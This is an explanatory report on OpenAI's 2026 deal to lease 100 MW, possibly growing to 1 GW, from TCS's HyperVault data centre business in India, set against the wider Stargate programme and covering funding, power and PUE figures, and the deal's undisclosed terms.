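# The OpenAI–TCS data centre deal in India and Stargate's expansion beyond the United States

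## What Stargate is and what its $500 billion covers

In February 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of the Indian IT services company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). The deal starts with 100 megawatts of capacity in India and could grow to 1 gigawatt. OpenAI (2026) described it as part of "our global Stargate initiative".

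Stargate is OpenAI's name for its data centre programme. A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, and OpenAI needs very large ones to train its models and then run them for users (called inference). Developers state a site's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, where 1 GW is 1,000 MW, because the electricity a facility can draw determines how much computing it can deliver, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

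In January 2025, four partners announced Stargate as a new company that would build data centres in the United States. Within a few months, OpenAI was using the name for its computing supply in general, including sites abroad. The Indian deal is part of Stargate in this broader sense, while the $500 billion figure refers to the original US company.

### The White House announcement

President Donald Trump introduced the project at the White House on 21 January 2025, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. Trump said a new American company would invest at least $500 billion in the United States and create more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", according to Just Security.

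OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank co-signed, set out the terms the same day. Stargate intended to spend the $500 billion over four years and to start deploying $100 billion immediately. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners, with no stated commitment to provide money.

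The announcement did not break down the funding by partner. A day later, *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* (Mascarenhas and Efrati, The Information) reported that Altman had told colleagues the two lead partners, OpenAI and SoftBank, would each commit $19 billion. OpenAI would hold 40% of the venture, and Reuters (2025), relaying the report, added that Altman's remarks implied the same share for SoftBank. Oracle and MGX would put in a combined $7 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*. These commitments total $45 billion, less than half of the first $100 billion, and the partners expected to borrow much of the rest. OpenAI had raised only about $20 billion in its history, some of it in cloud credits, so it would probably have to sell shares or take on debt to pay its $19 billion.

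Elon Musk attacked the plan's funding. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI and then had a job in the White House, wrote that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman rejected the claim, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *Sam Altman hits back at Elon Musk's claims Stargate has no money*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, declined to vouch for anyone else's budget, saying "I'm good for my $80 billion" (Pringle, 2025, *Satya Nadella says he’s ’good for $80 billion’*). Musk was a competitor and cited only unnamed "good authority" for the SoftBank figure. Still, the reported contributions support a milder version of his complaint, that the partners had yet to find most of the $500 billion on the day of the announcement.

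### From a joint venture to a label

Six months later the new company had not completed any data centre deals. Brown and Jin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off* that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed on crucial terms, including where to build. According to Oreskovic's (2025) summary in *Stargate at the starting gate*, the partners had cut their near-term goal to one small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. OpenAI and SoftBank replied that they were advancing projects in several states.

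That same week, however, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced an agreement for 4.5 GW of additional capacity in the United States and reported that parts of the first site, at Abilene in Texas, were already running. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI made the agreement directly with Oracle. The announcement also redefined Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. From then on, a data centre could be a Stargate site without the joint venture's involvement. The venture itself seems to have remained a shell. According to three people involved, cited by The Information and relayed in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, it had no staff and was not actively developing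 any data centres in February 2026.

Under the broader definition, the American plans grew quickly despite delays. In August 2025 SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, admitted that trouble choosing sites and coordinating the parties had put the project behind schedule, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). In September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin, though they disclosed the Wisconsin location only later. OpenAI (2025) wrote that these sites, together with Abilene and the CoreWeave projects, brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Oracle's part alone exceeded $300 billion over five years.

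Only a small part of Stargate's planned capacity was operating in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company statements, counted seven American sites that month in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). They had more than 9 GW planned between them and about 0.6 GW in operation, all of it at Abilene. The same month, OpenAI declared in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its 10 GW goal, little more than a year after the White House announcement. It described the goal as to "secure" 10 GW, which can only mean having sites and contracts in hand, since so little was operating. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus, as large as the whole original goal, from the SoftBank company SB Energy, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s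 SB Energy* (2026).

### Where the $500 billion was to go

OpenAI has restated its pledge several times, with some changes in the figures and none in the country.

| Statement | Money | Power | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | no figure | "in the United States" |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | $500 billion over four years | 10 GW | "in the U.S." |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | $500 billion | 10 GW | "U.S. AI infrastructure" |
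| OpenAI, April 2026 | no figure | 10 GW by 2029 | "in the United States" |
| OpenAI on the Indian deal, February 2026 | no figure | 100 MW, potentially 1 GW | India |

The written announcement of January 2025 does not include the 10 GW figure. OpenAI later added the figure to its description of the White House pledge, and by April 2026 the company was leading with 10 GW and had dropped the dollar amount.

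OpenAI's tally of its capacity, like its wording, suggests that a foreign site can carry the Stargate name without counting towards the $500 billion pledge. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, which its *Introducing Stargate UAE* called "the first international deployment of Stargate". Four months later, when OpenAI added up its nearly 7 GW, it listed the five new American sites, Abilene and the work with CoreWeave, but not Abu Dhabi. Nothing in OpenAI's announcement of the Indian deal suggests that India is an exception.

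Some coverage of that deal confused the $500 billion US programme with Stargate's global expansion. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business* described Stargate as a $500 billion programme to build data centres "globally". Reuters' *India's Tata signs up OpenAI as customer for data centre business* (Vengattil, 2026) called Stargate a global initiative, then gave its size as $500 billion without mentioning that the money was for the United States. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI uses the same name for both. But OpenAI's Indian announcement gave no dollar figure, and Tata Group's (2026) announcement of the same agreement did not mention Stargate, so neither text supports counting the Indian capacity as part of the $500 billion.

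### OpenAI for Countries

Stargate expanded abroad through OpenAI for Countries, a programme the company launched on 7 May 2025. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, traced the idea to the AI Action Summit in Paris earlier that year, where several governments had expressed interest in having their own Stargate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

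OpenAI (2025) described the programme as an initiative "within the Stargate project". OpenAI would help partner governments build data centre capacity in their own countries, so that they could keep control of their data. It would provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, for use in areas such as health care, education and public services. It would keep developing the security controls around its models, including the physical security of the data centres. It would also help to raise a national fund for start-ups, with local money and some of OpenAI's own. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten such projects in a first phase, all in coordination with the US government.

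In a later paper on the programme's security, OpenAI wrote more plainly that partner nations' commitments were to expand Stargate "here in the U.S." It named keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as one of three guiding principles, and noted its contacts with the officials who oversee export controls. The Abu Dhabi agreement, the first under the programme, followed this design by pairing the local cluster with an Emirati investment in American Stargate sites. Foreign investment could therefore count towards the American build-out, even if data centres built abroad did not.

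By early 2026 the programme had a new head, the former British finance minister George Osborne, and a broader range of offers. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* lists education, health, skills training, cybersecurity, disaster relief and support for start-ups among the new ones, which made a data centre one option among several. At its Indian launch, OpenAI similarly announced local computing capacity together with training schemes and ChatGPT licences for universities. However, its partner there was a business group rather than a government, and neither side mentioned any Indian investment in the United States.

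### Who does what in a data centre deal

"OpenAI's data centre" is usually a loose expression. One company may provide the land and put up the building, another may supply the electricity, a third may buy the chips, and a fourth may pay to use the finished machines.

Several other companies provide the infrastructure at Abilene, OpenAI's flagship site. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* lists the site as part of Lancium's 1,100-acre campus. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, develops and operates the data centre, which draws power from both the Texas grid and on-site gas generators, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks such projects. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

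Other sites divide the work differently. In Shackelford County, also in Texas, Vantage Data Centers is building the campus and a separate firm, VoltaGrid, is to power it. In November 2026 VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 gas engines there, with a total capacity of 2,582 MW, according to Thomas (2026) in Cleanview's newsletter. At another Texas site, SoftBank and OpenAI both wanted control and agreed on their roles only after a very long meeting in Tokyo. SoftBank would own and develop the site, while OpenAI would control the design and take a long lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*.

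The most expensive of these jobs is buying the chips. A *passive* data centre is a building with power and cooling, for which the tenant or another party supplies the chips; an *active* one includes them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of 1 GW of computing at about $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. On those figures, a passive site costs its builder less than a third as much as an active one of the same size. The estimate does not adjust for local prices, so it is only a rough guide to India. Even so, the sum Vengattil reported for TCS's plans, up to $7 billion for 1 GW, is for construction and would not come close to paying for the chips.

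A data centre's size in megawatts can refer to its *IT load*, which is the power available to the computing equipment, or to the site's total power, which also covers cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. The ratio of total power to IT load is called *power usage effectiveness* (PUE). Strictly, PUE compares energy use over a period, and Epoch AI uses the term peak PUE for the ratio at the maximum power a site can draw. A data centre with an IT load of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.3 needs 100 × 1.3 = 130 MW in total. If the 100 MW were instead the total, only 100 ÷ 1.3, or about 77 MW, would reach the computers. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence about a site.

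Epoch AI estimates that each of the eight buildings at Abilene has an IT load of 103 MW and a total power of about 147 MW, a ratio of 1.43. The campus can therefore be reported as either 824 MW or 1.2 GW, and both figures are correct. OpenAI and Tata did not specify which measure they were using when they announced their 100 MW in February 2026.

An *anchor customer* is the large first tenant whose commitment justifies building a site. An *offtaker* commits to taking a site's computing capacity without owning the site. The term comes from the energy business, where power plants sell their output this way. OpenAI is an offtaker at Abilene, through Oracle. In India, it is the anchor customer of a data centre business that TCS had set up the year before.

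## How OpenAI came to TCS's new data centre business in 2025

At the start of 2025, OpenAI had no office in India and TCS had not announced a data centre business. OpenAI spent much of the year looking for an Indian partner, and TCS decided to build data centres before it had a customer for them. By December the two companies were reportedly negotiating over hundreds of megawatts of capacity.

### OpenAI's search for a partner

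India was OpenAI's second-largest market after the United States. The number of ChatGPT users in India had more than quadrupled in a year, and the country had more student users than any other, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's First India Office Will Be in Delhi*. On 22 August 2025, OpenAI said it would open its first Indian office in New Delhi later that year. It had already registered a legal entity and started hiring. That same week it launched a $4.60 monthly plan, its cheapest in the country, according to The National's *OpenAI to solidify India presence with first office in New Delhi* (2025).

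OpenAI seems to have started looking for computing capacity in India before it opened its office there. In February 2025, sources told Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, that OpenAI had started setting up data centre operations in India to cope with growing use. The newspaper mentioned that report again in *TCS eyes tieups with Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, Google for data-centre biz*.

In March, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks with Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, whose businesses include oil refining and the telecoms operator Jio. According to Dey and Shah (2025), in *OpenAI, Meta in talks with Reliance for AI partnerships, The Information reports*, Jio might distribute ChatGPT, and Reliance might sell OpenAI's models to business customers. Reliance had also discussed running the models in a 3 GW data centre it was planning at Jamnagar, Gujarat, so that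 local customers' data would stay in India. Reliance had discussed selling data centre capacity to OpenAI as well, according to Reuters' *OpenAI And Meta Seek AI Alliance With India's Reliance* (2025). That would have made OpenAI a customer in another company's data centre, the role it later took with TCS.

OpenAI made a smaller commitment in May, when it said it would store data inside India for Indian organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or its API, as Business Standard noted. Storing data takes only ordinary servers, not the data centre full of AI chips needed to run the models in the country.

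The first report of a specific size came on 1 September. OpenAI was looking for local partners for a data centre of at least 1 GW, which could be among the largest in India, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans India Data Center in Major Stargate Expansion* (2025). Palyekar (2025) wrote in *OpenAI plans India data center with at least 1 gigawatt capacity* that the location and timetable were still uncertain. Reuters could not verify Bloomberg's report.

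The Economic Times, an Indian business daily, then reported that OpenAI had opened talks with four data centre and cloud companies, Yotta, CtrlS, Sify and E2E Networks, about their installed capacity, locations and power supply. According to Outlook Business' *Stargate Project May Land in India as OpenAI Holds Talks*, which relayed the report, the Indian government had asked OpenAI to bring Stargate to India and to store Indians' data there. OpenAI had also been talking to Reliance for more than six months, which fits The Information's report from March.

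OpenAI confirmed none of these talks, and both Bloomberg and The Information relied on unnamed sources. The Reliance talks are the best supported, since two news organisations reported them months apart with matching dates. Hsiao, in *OpenAI reportedly in talks with TCS to build AI data infrastructure*, relays an Economic Times report that the two companies failed to reach an agreement and that Reliance strengthened its ties with Google and Meta to build a 1 GW computing hub at Jamnagar. Kanchwala (2025) wrote in *OpenAI, TCS In Advanced Talks For Landmark AI Partnership In India* that OpenAI then turned to the Tata Group for TCS's experience with business customers and its new data centre plans.

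### Why a software company went into data centres

TCS builds and maintains software for other companies, and by late 2025 it had almost stopped growing. Its revenue had stayed between $7.4 billion and $7.7 billion a quarter for more than a year, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. In the quarter to September 2025, revenue was 0.8% higher than the previous quarter but 3.3% lower than a year earlier, after adjusting for exchange rates. The workforce shrank by almost 20,000 people that quarter, through layoffs and ordinary departures.

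AI was also a possible threat to the core business. On the 9 October results call, transcribed in TCS's *Earnings Conference Call* (2025), an HSBC analyst asked whether AI was pushing down the price of software development. K Krithivasan, the chief executive, blamed the wider economy for the slow growth. But Aarthi Subramanian, the chief operating officer, said AI could make software engineering 10% to 15% more productive at first and 20% to 25% later. Gains of that size are a problem for a company that charges for its employees' effort, because the same project needs fewer paid hours.

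Krithivasan announced on the call that the board had approved a new subsidiary to build a "sovereign AI datacenter" of up to 1 GW. By "sovereign" he meant that all the data and computing would stay in India. The main reason he gave was that India would need far more data centre space than operators had committed to build. Long contracts would also bring in steady income, which TCS's project work does not guarantee.

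The hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) were already clients and partners of TCS, and Krithivasan hoped that housing their computers would strengthen those relationships. Other Tata companies worked in electricity, property, project management and telecoms, all of which a data centre needs.

TCS could also afford the move. It held $6.3 billion in invested funds at the end of September and had generated $1.4 billion of free cash flow that quarter. It had been returning 80% to 100% of its free cash flow to shareholders each year, and some investors thought it too cautious. Samir Seksaria, the finance chief, complained later that month that the company got "beaten on both sides for spending the money or not spending the money".

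At the time of its October call, TCS had no customer and was only in conversation with possible ones. An investor asked on the call whether it had a deal with a large consortium "like a Stargate", either as a co-investor or as a tenant. Seksaria replied only with general categories of customer. When an analyst assumed that buyers had made commitments, Krithivasan corrected him, saying, "I did not say demand commitment." He had used those words earlier in the call, but about commitments that TCS "could get".

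### How HyperVault would build

TCS incorporated the subsidiary, HyperVault AI Data Center Limited, on 29 October 2025, according to TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI* (2025). Two days later, TCS held a call to explain the business to investors. Seksaria appeared with Mangesh Sathe, the chief strategy officer, and Deepesh Nanda, an energy specialist who had held senior roles at Tata Power and GE. Kawaljeet Saluja of the brokerage Kotak asked the questions. The transcript, which TCS (2025) filed with the Indian stock exchanges, is the fullest public account of how TCS intended HyperVault to work.

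HyperVault would build only passive data centres, where customers install their own computers (colocation). Seksaria said that owning the chips would take more capital and that HyperVault would have to replace them as the technology advanced. HyperVault would consider supplying chips only under a separate agreement with an anchor customer. TCS also hoped to earn fees for installing customers' equipment, since Sathe thought many AI companies lacked the staff to do it themselves.

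TCS would build in phases of 100 to 200 MW and expected to reach a full gigawatt in five to seven years. Krithivasan had said earlier in October that the company planned to spread the work evenly over that period and would speed up if demand grew.

Each phase would depend on an anchor customer, either an AI company or a hyperscaler, taking most or all of the space. "We are not building any speculative capacity," Nanda said. HyperVault would offer any remaining space to Indian businesses and the government. It aimed to finish construction within 18 months of getting the land.

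Saluja doubted that firm demand would come so early. He said hyperscalers in developed markets often sign before construction starts because permits are fairly easy to get, but in India they tend to pick a location and wait for all the approvals before committing. He asked whether HyperVault already had a firm contract. Nanda said there was "active interest" and that customers were making enquiries. Seksaria later confirmed that negotiations were at an early stage and that no contract was final.

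HyperVault builds only for firm demand, which protects TCS from paying for empty buildings. How much of the 1 GW target it builds therefore depends on customers' orders, and it would build only 200 MW if that was all they ordered.

The schedule was tight. On the 9 October call, Seksaria had expected the first revenue in 18 to 24 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. If construction took 18 months, HyperVault would need land by April 2026 to meet that date. At the end of October it was still looking at sites in areas including Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bangalore, New Delhi and Pune.

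HyperVault expected to earn most of its money from rent, along with a margin on the electricity it supplied. Networking would bring in little, since data centres typically pass that cost on to the customer. Saluja pointed out that data centres in India usually do the same with electricity. Nanda replied that HyperVault would use a large share of renewable power, which he said would cost less than grid power, leaving room for a profit while keeping prices competitive. He called this a "directional answer". HyperVault had not signed a contract, so it could not yet know whether a large customer would let it keep a margin on electricity.

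### Designing for AI chips

HyperVault designed its sites for AI from the start, which affects how densely the computers are packed and how they are cooled. AI chips draw a lot of power and work best close together, so a rack (a tall cabinet of servers) built for AI can use many times as much electricity as an ordinary one. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. At high densities, blowing cold air through the racks becomes impractical, and liquid carries heat away much more effectively.

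The figures from the call show how far the plan differed from a conventional Indian data centre.

| | HyperVault's plan | Conventional air-cooled site in India |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 240 kW on average, from 50 kW to about 370 kW | 10 to 12 kW |
| Cooling | more than 70% liquid | air |
| PUE | 1.25 to 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 |
| Construction cost per MW | about ₹45 crore | about ₹35 crore |

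About 420 racks at 240 kW each would use 100 MW of IT load, compared with more than 8,000 racks at 12 kW each. To run 100 MW of computers, a site with HyperVault's intended PUE would need 125 to 130 MW in total, while a conventional Indian site would need 145 to 160 MW. HyperVault's figures were design targets, as it had yet to build anything. Nanda also said that each site's PUE would depend on what its customer ordered.

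Saluja questioned whether anyone in India needed racks this dense. He thought they made sense mainly for training large language models, and that ordinary racks could handle most other work. Sathe would not predict how customers would split capacity between training and inference, but argued that AI chips needed this kind of infrastructure for both. Nanda said international AI companies were already asking for such capacity, in multiples of about 100 MW.

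For reliability, HyperVault planned to connect each site to the grid through two different substations and to add its own power supply. Each site would also have enough backup equipment to rate slightly above level three on the industry's usual four-level scale. Nanda considered the Indian grid an advantage because he said developers there could rely on it. Western developers often have to generate power on site because they cannot get a grid connection, as some of the Texas projects do with gas.

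### What a gigawatt would cost

Krithivasan estimated the construction cost at about $1 billion for every 150 MW. At that rate, 1 GW would cost about $6.7 billion, within the $6 billion to $7 billion range that Saluja quoted on the later call. The HSBC analyst had expected closer to $20 billion, based on projects elsewhere. TCS's figure is lower partly because it excludes the computers.

Nanda's figure of ₹45 crore per MW gives a lower total of ₹45,000 crore for 1 GW (a crore is ten million), or roughly $5.1 billion at the exchange rate of late 2025. He said his figure left out interest during construction, which would account for some of the gap. TCS did not explain the rest. Its estimate had risen by September 2026, when HyperVault announced a campus in Hyderabad of up to 1 GW with a budget of up to ₹70,000 crore, as Outlook Business reported. That is ₹70 crore per MW, or about $7.4 billion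 in total. The increase is smaller in dollars, partly because the rupee had weakened.

Seksaria expected each phase to earn an internal rate of return in the "mid to high teens". This is a project's yearly percentage return, accounting for when costs and income occur. He said it was comfortably above what it would cost TCS to raise the capital. TCS had no signed rents at the time, so the figure was a target for negotiations.

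### The worry about capital

Many analysts disliked the plan because TCS's existing business needs so little capital. In the financial year to March 2025, its return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) was 51%, which few data centres can match. The brokerage BOBCaps called the plan "negatively surprising" and estimated that the new business would have a return on equity in the teens, according to Business Recorder's *TCS's $7bn India data centre bet raises questions over returns, fit* (2025). Karan Uppal of PhillipCapital expected it to lower TCS's overall returns. Jefferies saw little overlap with IT services and doubted that data centres would add much to growth. TCS shares fell by as much as 1.5% the day after the announcement.

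Other brokers were more positive. JM Financial welcomed TCS's willingness to invest its money, and Outlook Business found that most brokerages expected the venture to add value, though they had left it out of their growth forecasts. Motilal Oswal described it as a low-technology business with steady income.

Seksaria said the new business's return on equity "will be low", though he expected TCS as a whole to stay level with its best competitors. He said the company would spread the spending over several years and that partners and lenders would provide much of the money. TCS kept its policy of paying shareholders 80% to 100% of free cash flow, but it measures that cash flow after investments, so heavy spending on data centres could still reduce the payout.

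This reply addresses the size of the risk better than whether the business suits TCS. An analyst at the brokerage IIFL asked why TCS had not chosen something closer to its main work, such as software. Krithivasan answered that the hyperscalers were already large clients and that AI companies might need space in India, according to TCS. That is a plausible way to win tenants, but it does not show that they will then buy more IT services. The later deal with OpenAI gave the idea some support, since it covered both data centre capacity and the use of OpenAI's products across the Tata Group.

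### TPG's investment

Within weeks, on 20 November 2025, TCS announced that it and TPG, an American investment firm, would together invest up to ₹18,000 crore in HyperVault over the next few years. TPG would contribute at most ₹8,820 crore, or about $1 billion, and end up owning between 27.5% and 49% of the company. It would invest through its climate and Asian property businesses, which reflects how much a data centre depends on energy and land. HyperVault would borrow money in addition to the partners' investment.

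Under the agreement, TCS would contribute ₹9,180 crore, a little over $1 billion, if the partners invested the full ₹18,000 crore and TPG paid its maximum. That is about a sixth of the funds TCS held in September 2025, which supports Seksaria's claim that the company could afford the investment.

The partners' combined investment of roughly $2 billion would cover about 30% of the cost of a gigawatt, originally estimated at $6 billion to $7 billion. Lenders would have to supply most of the rest. Seksaria had declined to give a ratio of debt to equity, saying only that it would be typical for data centres. Heavy debt makes a long contract with a reliable tenant more important, because the rent has to cover the interest.

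Only a small part of the money had arrived by the following spring. TPG completed the deal on 9 March 2026, taking a 49% stake and paying in ₹199 crore, just over 2% of its maximum, according to TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI* (2026). HyperVault was worth about ₹208 crore at the end of December and had earned no revenue by then. Together, these sums come to about ₹400 crore, which at ₹45 crore per MW would pay for less than 10 MW without borrowing. The headline figure of ₹18,000 crore was a ceiling on future investment, and the small initial sum is consistent with a company that adds capital as it builds.

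### The talks over 500 megawatts

In early December 2025, the Economic Times reported that OpenAI and TCS were in advanced talks. According to Outlook Business' summary of the report, *OpenAI in Advanced Talks with TCS to Bring “Stargate” Compute to India*, OpenAI wanted to lease at least 500 MW from HyperVault to train and run its models in India. The two companies would also develop AI agents for business customers. Senior TCS executives had travelled to the United States to settle the terms, and an announcement could come by the end of the year.

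There was no sign that OpenAI would take a stake in HyperVault. Tata executives reportedly wanted to avoid relying too heavily on one customer while they courted other AI companies. A 500 MW lease would already have filled half of the planned gigawatt.

Business Standard gave a more cautious account on 4 December. Its sources said that talks with OpenAI were "early-stage" and that TCS was close to signing with Microsoft and Google. The Microsoft and Google agreements concerned joint products for businesses, while OpenAI was the possible anchor customer for the data centres. Business Standard reported that TCS expected to close its various partnerships within about three months.

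OpenAI and Tata announced their agreement eleven weeks later, on 18 February 2026. The speed suggests that the Economic Times was more accurate about how far the talks had advanced, but its figure of 500 MW was much too high for an initial commitment. OpenAI signed up for 100 MW in the first phase.

Neither company explained why the agreement was for 100 MW instead of 500 MW. The larger figure may have been a total for several phases, or the two sides may have settled for less during negotiations. The 100 MW was the smallest phase that HyperVault had said it would build.

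## The February 2026 agreement and its terms

OpenAI announced the agreement on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, and TCS published its own announcement in Mumbai the next day. The contract is not public, so the main evidence of its terms is the two announcements and what TCS later told its investors. Both announcements give the data centre's capacity as 100 MW at first and 1 GW later, but they differ on how firm the 1 GW figure is. They also differ widely on how many Tata employees will use OpenAI's software.

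### Two accounts of one deal

Besides the data centre, the deal covers two OpenAI products: ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, and Codex, a tool that writes and edits software.

| | OpenAI, 18 February | TCS, 19 February |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's role | HyperVault's "first customer" | partner in developing AI infrastructure |
| Duration | not stated | "multi-year" |
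| First phase | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Later growth | "potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time" | "an option to scale to 1 GW" |
| Use of the capacity | running OpenAI's models in India | "next-generation AI workloads" |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | hundreds of thousands of TCS employees to start with, then the wider Tata Group | "several thousand" Tata Group employees |
| Codex | TCS "intends" to standardise software development with it | TCS will use it in software engineering |
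| Training | professional certifications | AI training for young people |

Most of these differences are in emphasis. Only OpenAI called itself the first customer and only TCS called the partnership multi-year, but the two descriptions are consistent.

The employee numbers are harder to reconcile. TCS alone had 584,519 employees at the end of March 2026. OpenAI's "hundreds of thousands" would be at least a third of that number, and TCS's "several thousand" would be around 1%. The smaller number may be a first batch, since TCS wrote that these employees "will get access", whereas OpenAI wrote that Tata "plans to deploy" the product over several years. But OpenAI put the hundreds of thousands at the start of the rollout, so the companies at least described its pace differently. TCS's number is safer to rely on because the Tata Group is the buyer.

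### How firm the 100 MW and the 1 GW are

An option in a lease usually gives the tenant a right to take more space later, often at a price and by a date set in advance, and the landlord has to keep that space available. The word "potential" creates no such right. TCS did not disclose who holds the option, when it expires or whether it fixes a price.

TCS's chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, used the word "option" loosely on the company's results call of 9 April. In her prepared remarks, she repeated that the deal came with "an option to scale to 1 GW". Later, answering an analyst, she called the 100 MW "committed capacity" but growth to 1 GW only an "opportunity", according to *Tata Consultancy Services Ltd. Call Transcript 2026* (2026). An opportunity is closer to OpenAI's "potential" than to a contractual right.

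HyperVault's initial plan also gives reason to doubt that OpenAI holds a firm claim on the full gigawatt. The plan was for one gigawatt in total, so a right to all of it would have left little for other customers. Subramanian said on the same call that TCS was having similar conversations with other AI companies and with hyperscalers. She put typical demand at 100 to 200 MW per customer, which places OpenAI's first phase at the low end of the range. HyperVault could still build more than it first planned, and TCS now advertises "more than 1 GW" of new capacity across several Indian locations. But nothing either company has published shows that OpenAI must take, or TCS must supply, more than 100 MW.

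The first 100 MW looks much firmer. In October 2025 TCS had no customer for its data centres. On a call six months later, Krithivasan, the chief executive, listed "winning customer commitments" among HyperVault's achievements, and OpenAI was the only data centre customer TCS named. In his shareholder letter for the 2025–26 annual report, he wrote that HyperVault had "secured customer commitments". The report also describes OpenAI as an anchor customer for the first 100 MW, according to Asati's article *TCS's ₹70,000 Crore AI Data Centre Bet* on the Indian investment site INDmoney. That matches HyperVault's policy of starting a phase only once it has an anchor customer.

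OpenAI's commitment may be conditional. TCS has not disclosed whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it does not use, or whether it can leave the agreement if HyperVault delivers late.

### What the companies left out

Neither announcement gives the rent, the length of the lease, the site, the chip supplier, the opening date or the conditions for growing beyond 100 MW.

Whether the project is profitable for TCS will depend largely on the rent and the length of the lease. "Multi-year" could mean three years or fifteen. HyperVault was aiming for an annual return in the mid to high teens. A building that earned 17% a year from steady income over 15 to 20 years would recover its construction cost in five to six years. With a three-year lease, HyperVault would have to find another tenant before it had recovered the full cost, with much of it still remaining, and lenders would probably charge more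 for that risk.

The companies promised 100 MW of capacity, which HyperVault could in principle spread over more than one building, although Shinde (2026) reported a single facility in Business Standard's *Tata Group, OpenAI announce partnership to build 100 MW data centre*. TCS has since announced a campus in Hyderabad, but Asati pointed out that it has not said OpenAI will occupy the whole campus.

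The announcements do not name a supplier for the chips, the most expensive item they leave unspecified. On 16 February, three days before its OpenAI announcement, TCS announced that it would bring Helios to India. Helios is a design by the chip company AMD for complete racks of AI computers. Neither company's announcement of the OpenAI deal mentions AMD, and Subramanian listed the two agreements separately in April, so the timing alone does not show that OpenAI's capacity will run on AMD chips.

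It is unclear whether TCS will help supply the chips. TCS says HyperVault will start with data centre infrastructure and move towards "active compute-led services over time". An early customer such as OpenAI would therefore rent a building without chips. OpenAI would then have to buy the chips itself or find another company to buy them and rent them to it, as Oracle does at Abilene.

### How much computing 100 MW provides

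If the 100 MW is IT load, the first phase is about the size of one of the eight buildings at Abilene.

The number of racks depends on how much power each one draws. A fully equipped Nvidia rack draws around 132 kW, and the next generation should reach 240 kW, according to Intelligent Data Centres' *Building sustainable liquid-cooled data centres for next-gen workloads*. HyperVault's October 2025 plan assumed an average of 240 kW. TCS's later letters to shareholders mention racks above 160 kW, according to *TCS Details Next Phase of AI Shift With India High-Density Data Centers* by the news aggregator Particle.news, though that figure could be a minimum.

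At 240 kW per rack, 100 MW of IT load is enough for about 417 racks (100,000 ÷ 240). If the 100 MW is instead the site's total power, a PUE of 1.3 leaves about 77 MW for computing, enough for roughly 320 racks.

| Power per rack | Racks if 100 MW is IT load | Racks if 100 MW is total power |
|---|---|---|
| 132 kW | 758 | 583 |
| 160 kW | 625 | 481 |
| 240 kW | 417 | 321 |

These rack counts are upper limits, because they assume that AI racks use all of the IT load, and some of it goes to storage and to the equipment that connects the racks. A site's power is a better guide to its computing capacity than its rack count, because a 240 kW rack holds more or faster chips than a 132 kW one. Whether "100 MW" means total power or IT load therefore matters more than the choice of rack. If it means total power, OpenAI gets 23% less computing than if it means IT load.

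### The cost with and without chips

Epoch AI estimates that 412 MW of IT power at Abilene, equal to four of the eight buildings, has a capital cost of $15.6 billion. At that rate, a fully equipped 100 MW site would cost roughly $3.8 billion, including about $2.6 billion for servers and networks by Epoch AI's general breakdown.

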